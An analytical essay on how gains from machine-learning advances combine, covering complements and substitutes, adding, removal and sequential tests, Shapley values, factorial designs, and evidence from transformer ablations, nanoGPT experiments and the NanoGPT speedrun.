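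The evidence for LSTMs in this comparison is weaker than the evidence for transformers, because it shows only which optimizer the best teams chose and not how much performance they would have lost with Adam. Gundlach and colleagues trained their own LSTMs with an Adam-type optimizer but set its momentum to zero, which makes it behave much like RMSProp.

Researchers still disagree about why Adam trains transformers better than SGD. *Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) reviews the main explanations. One is that SGD learns rare tokens much more slowly than Adam, and in experiments the gap vanished when the data was balanced. Another is that gradients differ greatly in size across the parts of a transformer, so a single learning rate suits few of them. A third attributes the gap to extreme noise in the gradients, but Adam's advantage persists and even grows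 as the noise vanishes. The cause matters for forecasting. If it is rare tokens, Adam's gain depends on the data and should largely carry over to a new architecture trained on ordinary text, whereas a new architecture could remove the gain if the cause is uneven gradients.

Experiments on images support the idea that architecture affects whether Adam or SGD works better, but not a simple rule that transformers need Adam. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026), a transformer trained to classify images did about 12 percent better with SGD. ResNet50, an older image network, also did better with SGD, but this switched to Adam after the researchers added three features of newer designs one after another: layer normalization, a smoother activation function called GeLU, and depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel of the image separately.

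Smaller architectural changes can matter too. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026), cutting the number of attention heads in a small language model from 12 to 6 changed which optimizer came out best and the size of its advantage over AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The paper measures this advantage with a scaling exponent that describes the trained network, not with loss, so it can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain.

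Adam's gain also varies with batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Gundlach and colleagues measured the 1.67x gap with small batches of 64 sequences and found it nearly impossible to scale up an SGD-trained transformer with batches of more than 128. Adam's gain would probably be larger for a developer who needs large batches to keep many chips busy.

When two advances work well together, it is easy to count the gain from one of them twice. If researchers compare an Adam-trained transformer with the best LSTM, the measured gain already includes Adam's contribution, so multiplying it by Adam's factor of 1.67 would count that contribution twice.

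### Pairs that change category

Two advances can be complements at one setting and substitutes at another. The attention gate and sandwich normalization both stabilize training, and at a learning rate of 0.008 in the shorter runs, either one was enough to prevent the failure. Without the gate, sandwich normalization cut perplexity by 19 percent. If it cut the gated model's 7.325 by another 19 percent, perplexity would fall to 5.9, lower than any model of that size reached in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, even with almost nine times as much text. So the two are almost certainly substitutes at this learning rate.

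At a much higher learning rate, neither stabilizer may be enough on its own. Chen and colleagues found such a limit for normalized queries and keys, which kept training stable at a learning rate of 0.02 but not at 0.2. If two stabilizers together could prevent a failure that neither could prevent alone, they would be complements. At a low learning rate there is no failure to prevent, and they may be close to independent. Qiu and colleagues did not include a model with both stabilizers in their comparison, so there is much evidence only for moderate learning rates.

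An advance's gain can also depend on the rest of the training recipe. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each. One change was Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit. Muon lowered the loss by 0.060 in models with mixture-of-experts layers and by 0.041 in models without them. It lowered the loss by 0.038 in models where Gated DeltaNet replaced most of the attention layers, and by 0.063 in the others. Muon thus looks like a complement to mixture-of-experts layers and a substitute for Gated DeltaNet.

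These differences are measured in loss, and even independent advances have loss reductions that don't quite add up. But with a loss floor near 1.9, that effect would explain only about 0.001 of the 0.024 difference between models with and without Gated DeltaNet. The 16 combinations also cannot separate the effect of a pair from a joint effect of the other three changes, which is a more serious problem. Repeated runs gave similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't resolve this ambiguity.

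Sengupta also tested an attention gate like the one that had helped in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. It lowered the loss by 0.019 when added to the plain model, but made almost no difference on average across the tested combinations. Some of the other changes apparently made it redundant or interfered with it, though the experiment cannot show which.

### Advances that replace earlier ones

Replacement is an extreme form of substitution, because the new advance removes the old one from the model. The first transformers applied normalization after adding each layer's output to its input (post-norm). This made training prone to instability, and researchers later moved normalization to the start of each layer (pre-norm). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the field took some time to settle on pre-norm. An influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm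 better for translation between languages with plenty of training text. Pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep models, which take more compute to test.

Suppose post-norm gives a 1.5x gain over a model without normalization, and pre-norm gives 2x over the same model. Replacing post-norm with pre-norm then gives a further 1.33x (2/1.5), for a total gain of 2x. A history that lists the successive gains as 1.5x and 2x, instead of 1.5x and 1.33x, implies a total of 3x and so overstates it by half.

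Published gains are often measured against the simplest available baseline, which makes this error easy to make. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 10x on a programming benchmark for LATS, a system that lets a language model search through a tree of possible actions and reflect on its failures. The baseline was a model that saw only a few worked examples. LATS combines many techniques from earlier agents and outperforms them, so its gain already includes much of theirs. Multiplying its gain by theirs would count the same techniques twice.

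When a new advance replaces an old one, new models also lose the gains from anything that depended on the old one. For example, when transformers displaced LSTMs, refinements that only worked in LSTMs stopped contributing to new models. The product of all measured gains therefore includes gains that no current model benefits from.

An advance can stop providing a gain even if nothing replaces it in the model. Strong LSTM recipes relied on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing a small dataset. Gundlach and colleagues tried the recommended dropout settings on a small LSTM trained on web text, where there was little risk of memorization. With the learning rate tuned in both cases, the loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without. Dropout made the model worse because the larger dataset already prevented memorization. If developers run short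 of fresh text and train on the same text many times, memorization could become a problem again, and dropout might regain some of its value.

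## Three ways to measure one advance: added, removed or in sequence

Researchers can measure the gain from an advance in three ways. In an adding test, they add it to an old baseline and change nothing else. In a removal test, which most papers call an ablation, they take it out of a modern system. In a sequential test, they add several advances one at a time and record the gain at each step. All three tests give the same result if the advances are independent. If they aren't, a forecaster who multiplies published gains may get a total that depends on which test the researchers ran.

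### Adding and removal tests

Suppose A and B are complements that each give a 1.1x gain alone but 2x together. If we measure each by adding it to the old baseline, both get 1.1x, and the product is 1.21x. If we instead remove A from the full system, only B is left, and the gain over the old baseline falls from 2x to 1.1x. A's measured gain is then 2/1.1, or 1.82x. B's is the same, and the product is 3.31x.

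With substitutes the errors are reversed. If each advance gives 1.8x alone and the two together give 2x, adding tests imply a total of 3.24x. Removing either one reduces the gain by a factor of only 1.11, so removal tests imply a total of 1.23x.

| | A alone | B alone | True joint gain | Product of adding gains | Product of removal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1.1x | 1.1x | 2x | 1.21x | 3.31x |
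| Substitutes | 1.8x | 1.8x | 2x | 3.24x | 1.23x |

Two complementary advances produce an extra gain only when both are in place. Adding each one separately never produces that extra gain, so the product of the adding gains omits it. Removing either one loses all of the extra gain, so the product of the removal gains includes it twice.

This leads to an exact rule. Let a and b be the gains of the two advances alone and J their joint gain, all at the same loss. The adding tests give a product of

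a × b

Removing A leaves a gain of b, so A's removal gain is J/b. B's is J/a. Their product is

(J/b) × (J/a) = J² / (ab)

The two products multiply to J², so the true joint gain, J, is their geometric mean. This is √(1.21 × 3.31) ≈ 2 for the complements and √(3.24 × 1.23) ≈ 2 for the substitutes.

The two products also differ from the joint gain J by the same factor, in opposite directions. The removal product is J multiplied by the interaction factor, J/(ab), and the adding product is J divided by it. The two advances are complements if the removal product exceeds J, and substitutes if the adding product exceeds J.

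Researchers sometimes call gains "sub-multiplicative" when advances together achieve less than the product of their separate gains. The term is ambiguous unless they also say how they measured the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues use it for four changes to the transformer whose gains, measured by removing each change, multiply to 3.55x but whose joint gain was 1.33x, which points to complements. Davidson and colleagues also expected combined gains to fall short of the product, but they had mostly measured enhancements against models that lacked them, and a shortfall in gains measured that way would point to substitutes. The two papers therefore suggest opposite kinds of dependence, even though they seem to agree.

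With more than two advances, the geometric mean is exact as long as the advances interact only in pairs. The adding product leaves out each pair's interaction and the removal product includes it twice, so the mean includes it once. The mean is not exact when three advances have a joint effect beyond their pairwise interactions, because the removal product includes that effect three times and the mean includes it one and a half times. For example, suppose three advances give 2x each, 4x in every pair but only 5x together. The adding product is 8x, the removal product is 1.25³ or 1.95x, and their geometric mean is 3.95x, which is closer to the true 5x than either product. An overshoot reflects only the net effect of all the interactions, so a list that looks like complements overall may contain several pairs of substitutes.

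Anyone who has trained both the old baseline and the full system can measure the joint gain directly, without the rule. The rule is useful when one paper reports only the gains from adding advances and another reports only the gains from removing them, provided that both measured the gains at the same loss and in similar models.

### What researchers put in an advance's place

A removal test needs a replacement for whatever the researchers take out. A transformer without rotary encoding still needs some information about word order, so they have to choose an older encoding. The choice of replacement can affect the measured gain more than the advance itself does. Gundlach and colleagues tested RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalization, at the start of each layer. Its gain was 1.87x compared with the same normalization placed after each layer, but 1.09x compared with standard normalization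 at the start of each layer.

The measured gain also depends on the system's other settings. Developers tune these with all of a modern system's parts in place, so if a removal test keeps them unchanged, the measured gain includes the harm from settings that no longer fit. For example, if the learning rate is too high for a model without normalization, the test will overstate normalization's gain. Gundlach and colleagues reduced this problem by trying at least three learning rates for each removal. Tests that add an advance to an old baseline can instead understate its gain, because the baseline's settings may not suit it.

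Careful tests can rank the same advances differently depending on whether they add each one or remove it. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six improvements to DQN, a method by which a neural network learns to play Atari games. One of them, distributional learning, predicts the whole range of possible future rewards instead of their average. Added to DQN alone, it raised the median score from 79 to 164 percent of human performance. All six together reached 223 percent. But when the researchers removed one improvement at a time from the full combination, performance fell most without either replaying the most surprising experiences more often or learning from rewards several steps ahead.

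Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, ran both tests on the same components in nine much smaller tasks. They agreed that the full combination made the best all-round agent. But adding distributional learning to DQN sometimes lowered performance, as in a small version of the game Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised performance, as in Seaquest. Some of the disagreement about an advance's value therefore comes from the task, not the choice of test. These scores are not compute-equivalent gains, so they illustrate the change in ranking but don't give interaction factors.

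### Gains measured in sequence

In a sequential test, researchers start with an old method that needs compute C₀ to reach some target loss. They add one advance and need C₁, add another and need C₂, and so on. After three steps, the product of the gains is

(C₀/C₁) × (C₁/C₂) × (C₂/C₃) = C₀/C₃

Each intermediate term appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so it cancels, and the product is the total gain whatever the numbers are. This holds for complements (1.1x and then 1.82x), for substitutes (1.8x and then 1.11x), and even for a sequence in which one step makes the model worse. Successive records in training speedruns, where competitors race to train a model to a fixed loss, multiply to the total speedup for the same reason.

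A match between the product and the total is no evidence that the advances are independent, because gains measured in sequence always multiply to the total. Each gain holds only on top of the steps before it, so a forecaster can multiply the complete list of gains to get the total but can't safely drop one advance or apply a gain to a different baseline.

The order also determines how much credit each advance gets, even though the advances themselves are the same. In the example with complements, A accounts for 14 percent of the total log gain if it comes first and 86 percent if it comes second. In the example with substitutes, it accounts for 85 percent if it comes first and 15 percent if it comes second.

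*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) contains a well-known sequence of this kind. AlphaCode was a DeepMind system that wrote many candidate programs for each programming-contest problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted up to ten of the rest. Starting from a model with a billion parameters, its developers made six additions, one on top of another:

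| Addition | Solved with 1,000 candidates | Solved with 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Also learning to fill in masked text | 6.6% | 20.7% |
| Rescaling token probabilities in fine-tuning | 7.7% | 21.9% |
| Labels for each problem's topic and difficulty | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Labels for correct and incorrect solutions | 10.6% | 23.2% |
| GOLD, which favors solutions the model finds likely | 12.4% | 24.2% |
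| Clustering candidates by behavior | 12.2% | 28.4% |

In the column for 1,000 candidates, the labels for topic and difficulty seem to do harm. They lower the solve rate by 0.9 points, and chance would not easily explain the drop, since the 95 percent confidence intervals before and after don't overlap. The labels for correctness then raise the rate by 3.8 points, but the developers tested them only in models that already had the topic and difficulty labels. If the correctness labels need those earlier labels to work well, part of the 3.8 points should be credited to the earlier labels. Checking this would require a run that adds the correctness labels first.

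The value of clustering depends on how many candidates the system samples. Clustering groups programs that behave alike on generated inputs and submits one from each of the largest groups. With 1,000 candidates it made no clear difference, but with a million it was the most valuable addition, worth 4.2 points. The example tests eliminate over 99 percent of candidates, which leaves fewer than ten out of 1,000 on average, and the system can submit them all. Out of a million, thousands can remain, so the system has to choose among them. Clustering therefore complements large-scale sampling, and a developer who tested it before sampling at that scale became practical might have discarded it.

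Davidson and colleagues expressed the combined effect as a compute gain but did not divide it among the steps. With all six additions and 1,000 candidates, a model of 300 million parameters solved 7.5 percent of the problems. The plain billion-parameter model solved 6.7 percent and took about six times as much compute to train, so the joint gain was at least roughly 6x.

### When the performance level moves

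The terms cancel only if every step uses the same performance level. Suppose researchers measure the first advance at a loss of 5.3 and the second at 4.4. The denominator of the first gain is then C₁ at a loss of 5.3, and the numerator of the second is C₁ at a loss of 4.4. These are different amounts of compute, so they don't cancel.

Researchers who measure gains at fixed compute often change the loss at which they measure them without saying so. Each paper uses the previous paper's improved method as its baseline and reaches a lower loss, so each gain in the series is measured at a different loss.

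Multiplying gains measured at different losses gives the right total if each gain is the same at every loss, but some gains vary a lot with loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer gave a compute-equivalent gain of 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4. If a later advance gave transformers a further 2x at 4.4, the total gain over the LSTM at that loss would be 58x. Multiplying the 2x by the 7.9x measured at 5.3 would give only about 16x.

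Erdil and Besiroglu found a similar problem in image classification. They estimated how long algorithmic progress took to halve the compute needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. The halving time was 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and 0.67 months for 88 percent, which older methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach. A chain of gains that starts at an easy level and ends at a hard one mixes these very different rates.

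For AlphaCode, Davidson and colleagues found that increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million, with the other additions in place, was worth over 100x in training compute, though each use of the model then took much more compute. Multiplying this by the earlier 6x gives 600x, which would be a sound lower bound only if the additions were still worth at least 6x at a higher level of performance. The 6x comes from models that solved about 7 percent of the problems, while the 100x comes from a comparison with a model that solved about 17 percent.

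### Averaging over every order

If no order is the right one, a natural solution is to average an advance's gain over all of them. This average is the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a group's earnings among its members. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) mentions uses such as dividing an airport's costs among its users, and applies the method to competing problem-solving programs.

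To get an advance's Shapley value, list every order in which developers could have added the advances, note the log gain of this advance in each order, and take the average. With two advances there are only two orders. When A comes first, it gets a gain of a. When it comes second, it gets J/b. The average of the logarithms corresponds to a gain of

√(a × J/b)

This is the geometric mean of A's adding gain and its removal gain. Suppose X gives 2x alone, Y gives 3x alone, and together they give 4.5x:

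| Advance | Adding gain | Removal gain | Shapley gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2x | 1.5x | 1.73x | 37% |
| Y | 3x | 2.25x | 2.60x | 63% |
| Product | 6x | 3.38x | 4.5x | |

Shapley gains always multiply to the true total, because the gains in each order do. For two advances, the method splits the interaction equally between them. The interaction factor here is 0.75, so each advance's Shapley gain is its gain alone multiplied by the square root of 0.75.

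But an equal split is a convention for assigning credit, and it can produce a gain that no actual model shows. Suppose X gives 3x alone, and Y gives nothing alone but doubles the gain when added to X. Y's Shapley gain is then 1.41x, but a developer should expect 2x from Y if they already have X and 1x if they don't.

The average can be low even for an advance that is hard to replace. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) compares algorithms for a puzzle that combines planning a route with choosing what to steal along the way. Developers can keep a collection of such algorithms and pick the best one for each case. The algorithm CS2SA had the worst results by itself and the lowest Shapley value, but it added the most to a collection that already contained all the others, so removing it would do the most damage. S5 had the best results by itself and the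 highest Shapley value, but ranked only third by how much it added to the others.

Averaging over all orders also includes some that could not have happened, such as *Rainbow* before DQN. To avoid this, Lars Kotthoff has proposed a temporal Shapley value, described in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). It counts a method's contribution to the state of the art only from the date the method was created, so that early methods get credit for what later methods built on them. If every advance has a different date and advances are added strictly in date order, only one order is left and the result matches that of a sequential test.

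Erdil and Besiroglu used ordinary Shapley values to divide progress in image classification among better algorithms, more compute and more data, averaging each input's contribution over the six possible orders of adding them. Between AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and ViT-e, a much later model, they attributed 42 percent of the improvement to algorithms, 44 percent to compute and 15 percent to data. The share for algorithms ranged from 25 to 71 percent across the pairs of models they compared, and tended to be larger for early progress.

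They did not have to train models for every combination, because their fitted formula predicts the accuracy of, for example, 2012 algorithms with a modern amount of compute. Some of those predictions are for models unlike any that researchers have built, so the shares depend on the formula being right for those models. The shares divide accuracy rather than compute, although using log-odds instead of accuracy changed them little. They also treated all algorithmic progress as one input rather than as separate advances.

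### The cost of testing every combination

Calculating Shapley values requires the gain of every combination of advances. Each advance is either present or absent, so k advances have 2^k combinations, or four for two advances and 64 for six. Addition tests, removal tests and a single sequence each need only k + 1 combinations, which is why researchers mostly publish results from these three methods.

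Testing all 64 versions of the agent in *Rainbow* would have taken about 250 years on one processor. According to Obando-Ceron and Castro, training on one Atari game took about five days on one processor, and a convincing result needed 57 games with five repetitions each, or 1,425 processor-days per version. Measuring compute-equivalent gains takes even more compute per combination, because researchers have to tune each combination and may have to train it at several sizes to find how much compute it needs to reach the target loss.

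Full tests are practical when the models are small and the advances few. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), which presents a recommendation system, trains all eight combinations of three components independently, with the same training budget for each. It then measures the interaction between two components as

M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀

M is a performance score, and the two digits show whether each component is present. A positive result means the two components together improve the score by more than the sum of their separate improvements. If M is the log gain, the result equals the logarithm of the interaction factor. The paper calculates the interaction with and without the third component to show whether that component changes how the other two combine. To save compute, it adds a fourth component only to the best and most informative of the eight combinations.

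Fractional factorial designs save more. They test a carefully chosen part of the full set, and *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) explains how to choose it. Mark each advance as +1 if present and −1 if absent. Write out every combination of the first few advances, and set each remaining one by multiplying some of their marks together. With three advances, C can be the product of A and B, which cuts eight combinations to four. Suppose that A and B are the complements from before and C is useless:

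| A | B | C | Gain over the old baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | present | 1x |
| present | absent | absent | 1.1x |
| absent | present | absent | 1.1x |
| present | present | present | 2x |

To estimate C's gain, researchers compare the geometric mean of the two combinations that include it, 1.41x, with that of the two that don't, 1.1x. C therefore appears to give a 1.29x gain, even though it is useless. Because C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent, the estimate attributes their interaction to C. The design gives correct estimates if pairs of advances don't interact, but researchers testing whether gains multiply can't assume that.

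Larger designs, which statisticians classify by "resolution", require weaker assumptions. At resolution IV, interactions between pairs no longer distort the measured gains of single advances, but some pairs' interactions can't be told apart from those of other pairs. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) notes that at resolution V, the effects of single advances and of pairs can all be told apart. According to a table by the statistics company Minitab, 16 of the 256 possible combinations of eight advances are enough for resolution IV, while resolution V takes 16 of the 32 possible combinations of just five advances. Sengupta's design, with 16 combinations of five changes to a language model, is the same size as the latter.

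*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four additions to an AI agent that sets up scientific simulations, using a resolution IV design that covers eight of the 16 possible combinations. The paper points out that adding or removing one component at a time would miss two that help only in combination. It found that a documentation search tool lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other three additions had little effect. But the design can't distinguish an interaction between the search tool and a compulsory final check from one between the other two additions, an optional check and a set of notes. In every combination tested, if the additions in one pair are both present or both absent, so are those in the other pair.

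Even a resolution V design assumes that joint effects of three or more advances are small. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), which discusses the same problem in explaining a model's predictions, lists this as a usual assumption. In an ordinary experiment, specialists can use what they know to decide which interactions to ignore. For AI training, the assumption is doubtful when several advances relieve the same bottleneck. For example, two ways of stabilizing training can be nearly independent at a low learning rate but substitutes at a higher one, which is a joint effect of the two methods and the change in learning rate.

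## Experiments that combined several model changes

Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes singly and together by removing them from a modern transformer, while Sanderson and colleagues did the same by adding changes to a simpler one. Competitions to train small models quickly provide another kind of evidence, since they produce long sequences of changes, each added on top of the earlier ones.

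### Removing changes from a modern transformer

Gundlach and colleagues began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with all the modern components. They swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because it was the lowest that every altered version could reach.

| Modern component | Older equivalent | Gain |
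|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87x |
| RMSNorm | Standard layer normalization | 1.09x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | under 1.05x |

An activation function is the non-linear step inside a feed-forward layer. The gain for SwiGLU accounts for the extra parameters it needs. Sinusoidal encoding, which the first transformers used, adds a fixed wave pattern to each token according to its position. The learning-rate schedules differ in how quickly they lower the rate during training.

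The first four gains multiply to 3.43x, and including the schedule raises the product to 3.55x. Gundlach and colleagues measured the joint gain by training a "Retro" transformer with all the older components at once. The modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one.

Two of the single removals therefore increase the required compute more than removing everything does. A modern transformer with normalization moved to the end of each layer needs 1.87 times the compute of the full system, while the Retro transformer, which also normalizes at the end, needs only 1.33 times as much. Removing the post-norm model's remaining modern components (the newer activation, position encoding, schedule and type of normalization) would thus reduce its training compute by about 30 percent.

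Gundlach and colleagues explain this with their analogy of a Model T engine in a modern car, which describes parts that are complements. Suppose a modern car is twice as good as a Model T, but a modern car with a Model T engine is only 0.8 times as good. Removing the modern engine then makes the car worse by a factor of 2/0.8, or 2.5x, which is more than the entire 2x gain between the two cars. Fitting the modern engine into a Model T might give 1.2x, and would surely not give more than the complete modern car does. The interaction factor is then 2/(1.2 × 0.8), or about 2.1. The engine and the other modern parts improve the car far more together than their separate gains suggest, so the removal tests overestimate the gains.

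A second comparison starts from an LSTM. Multiplying the component gains by the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Retro transformer predicts 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x. This adds almost no separate confirmation, because the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer, worth about 6x, is part of both the prediction and the measurement and cancels when the two are compared. In both comparisons, the product is too large by a factor of about 2.7, and the excess comes from the same five removal tests.

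### How much of the gap could be measurement

The joint gain of 1.33x comes from scaling fits, which are curves through the best results of models of many sizes. But in a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training curves, which follow the loss of one model as it trains. In that comparison, the modern transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

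They used scaling fits wherever they had them, but had none for most single removals. The product of 3.55x therefore rests on individual runs, and 2.7x is the more comparable joint gain. The product then exceeds the joint gain by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7, which removes about 70 percent of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The gap in the LSTM comparison also shrinks. On individual curves, the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer gives a gain of 2.2x, which lowers the prediction from 21.7x to 7.8x, against a measured 5.9x.

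The two joint gains also imply very different effects for the changes in the old model. By the geometric-mean rule for pairwise interactions, a joint gain of 1.33x and a removal product of 3.55x imply an adding product of 0.5x, meaning that the changes, each added separately to the Retro transformer, would on balance have made it worse. This seems unlikely, because researchers adopted the changes largely by comparing them with the methods of the day. A joint gain of 2.7x implies a more plausible adding product of 2x.

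Differences in tuning could account for some of the rest. For the removal tests, Gundlach and colleagues tried learning rates of about 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01, and tried more only if the middle one was not the best. For the scaling fits, they tried eight rates at each of 11 model widths and fitted a separate rule for the Retro transformer. The complete old recipe was therefore tuned more carefully than the modern recipe with one old part, which would push the product up. They also used 40 training tokens per parameter for the scaling fits and 20 for the removal tests.

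Small measurement errors could explain the remaining gap. If the tests overstated each of the five gains by a little under 6 percent, the true product would be 2.7x. Rotary encoding alone could also explain it. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.44x from rotary encoding but cite an earlier study that found only 10 to 30 percent, and using the low end of that range, 1.1x, also lowers the product to 2.7x. They expect this gain to depend on text length, and their own models read only 128 tokens at a time.

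So the experiment is evidence that the changes are complements, but the effect is probably much weaker than the headline numbers, and measurement error could explain all of the excess. It is also weak evidence about large models, because a transformer needs only about 10^15 FLOPs to reach a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the older methods might exist. For example, SGD long seemed inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

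### Adding changes to nanoGPT

Sanderson and colleagues measured the gains from adding changes to a model trained with Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a compact program for training models like GPT-2. They trained a baseline for 50,000 steps and recorded its final loss. They then added one change at a time and counted the steps the new model needed to reach that loss. Each step used the same number of operations at a given model size, so a model that reached it in 25,000 steps had a gain of 2x.

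The changes were layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, which organizes the attention calculation to move less data in and out of a chip's main memory.

| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.836x | 1.421x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.870x | 1.350x |
| FlashAttention | 1.063x | 1.000x |
| Product of the three | 3.65x | 1.92x |
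| Measured together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The product of the individual gains exceeds the measured combined gain by 5 percent in the smaller model and 7 percent in the larger one. Because these tests add changes rather than remove them, this suggests that the changes are very weak substitutes. Together, they achieve 96 percent of the expected log gain in the smaller model and 90 percent in the larger one.

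FlashAttention gives a check on the size of the measurement errors. It changes how the chip carries out attention but not what attention calculates, so its compute-equivalent gain should be 1, and the 1.063x measured in the smaller model is probably noise. If we replace that figure with 1, the product of the individual gains falls to 3.43x, slightly below the measured combined gain of 3.48x, and the changes become very weak complements instead of substitutes. FlashAttention did cut training time, from 106 to 83 minutes in the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger one.

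The resolution of the loss curves is another limit, because Sanderson and colleagues reported the loss only every 500 steps. If the gains had multiplied exactly, the small combined model would have reached the target after about 13,700 steps. It took about 14,400, and the difference of about 700 steps is little more than one reporting interval.

For the larger model, the three changes look like complements at fixed compute but weak substitutes at fixed loss. After 50,000 steps, layer normalization had lowered the loss by 0.044, rotary encoding by 0.144 and FlashAttention by 0.010. Together they lowered it by 0.255, more than the sum of 0.198, whereas independent advances should give slightly less than the sum. Rotary encoding ended with a much lower loss than layer normalization but took longer to pass the baseline, so its advantage must have come late in the run. Training the baseline for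 longer would show how much compute it needs to match the combination's final loss, and whether the changes are complements or substitutes.

Sanderson and colleagues note that their estimates assume the advances act independently, but suggest that the combination's strong result is a sign that they reinforce each other. The larger model's final losses fit this suggestion, but the compute-equivalent gains do not. Since FlashAttention should be neutral, the experiment effectively tests only one pair, layer normalization and rotary encoding. It also ran for only 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the training that a full-size nanoGPT model needs to converge.

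### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

Here are the results of both studies side by side:

| Study | Test | Product | Joint gain | Product ÷ joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, scaling fits | Removal | 3.55x | 1.33x | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, training curves | Removal | 3.55x | 2.7x | 1.3 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, 50 million parameters | Adding | 3.65x | 3.48x | 1.05 |
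| Sanderson and colleagues, 110 million parameters | Adding | 1.92x | 1.80x | 1.07 |

In all four cases, multiplying the separate effects of the changes overestimates their combined effect. This doesn't establish a general rule that combined gains fall short, because the removal tests suggest that the changes are complements, while the adding tests suggest that they are substitutes.

The two teams also tested different changes, with only rotary encoding in common. Sanderson and colleagues compared a model that has layer normalization with one that lacks it. Gundlach and colleagues always kept some form of normalization and varied its placement, which produced their largest gain. The effect of having normalization could be nearly independent of the position encoding even if moving the normalization disrupts several other components.

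For a pair like layer normalization and rotary encoding in a small model, multiplying gains measured by adding each change seems accurate to within about 10 percent. If the gains were measured by removing each change from a finely tuned system, the product could be more than double the actual combined gain. A forecaster therefore can't average the two results into a standard discount for combined gains.

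### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The main track began with a 124-million-parameter model that took 45 minutes. METR (2026) reports that by March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

Each record builds on the previous one, so the history is a sequential test, and the gains multiply to 31x whether or not the changes are independent. METR sorted the records by where the main idea came from. Contributors got 6.7x from ideas they imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0x from ideas they adapted, and 1.6x from ideas they invented. These figures depend partly on the order of the changes, because early contributors mostly caught up with published research, while later ones had to improve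 a system that already included it.

Many of the later records would have given no speedup without particular earlier ones. The Muon optimizer, which a contributor invented for the speedrun, uses a procedure called Newton–Schulz to make each update to a weight matrix orthogonal before applying it. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's account of the records set in mid-2025, describes two improvements to this step, neither of which helps a developer who trains with Adam. One is a more accurate procedure called Polar Express. The other halves the arithmetic in a matrix multiplication whose result is symmetric, by calculating one half of the result and copying it across.

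Other records replaced changes made in earlier ones. Record 12 adopted FlexAttention, a software tool for efficient attention patterns, for a 30 percent speedup. Contributors later switched to FlashAttention 3. Multiplying the two tools' gains over ordinary attention would count much of the same saving twice.

Contributors have also used removal tests to set records. One contributor tested removing each of the model's MLP (feed-forward) layers and found that the first mattered least. Dropping that layer and training for a few more steps made the run faster overall. The layer was presumably useful in the original model, but after so many other changes it no longer helped enough to justify the time it added.

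Some gains also grow because the rest of the run has become shorter. Saving one second of start-up time would have made the original 45-minute run only 0.04 percent faster, but it makes an 86-second run 1.2 percent faster. Savings on start-up and on the training steps are therefore complements. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' paper, warns that start-up and data loading may matter more as run times fall, and recommends counting operations instead of seconds. It attributes only about 1.1x of the total speedup so far to savings that don't reduce the number of operations, based on FLOP estimates that AI models made from the record logs.

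The records have two other weaknesses as a test of multiplication. A single record often combines several changes. Contributors also submit only what works, so a promising method that earlier changes have made redundant doesn't appear in the records. In a later study of 82 records, METR found that none since the 19th had cut the time by more than 8 percent, but that the average gain per record had stayed about the same. This steadiness could mean that advances aren't using up one another's gains, but it could equally mean that contributors are good at finding ideas that still help. In interviews, two of the most prolific contributors said that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

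Even an accepted change may not work as described. METR reports that an AI agent called Station found an attention-window setting that the compiled program had been ignoring, an error people had overlooked for months. A removal test would have exposed the error, because removing the setting would have made no difference.

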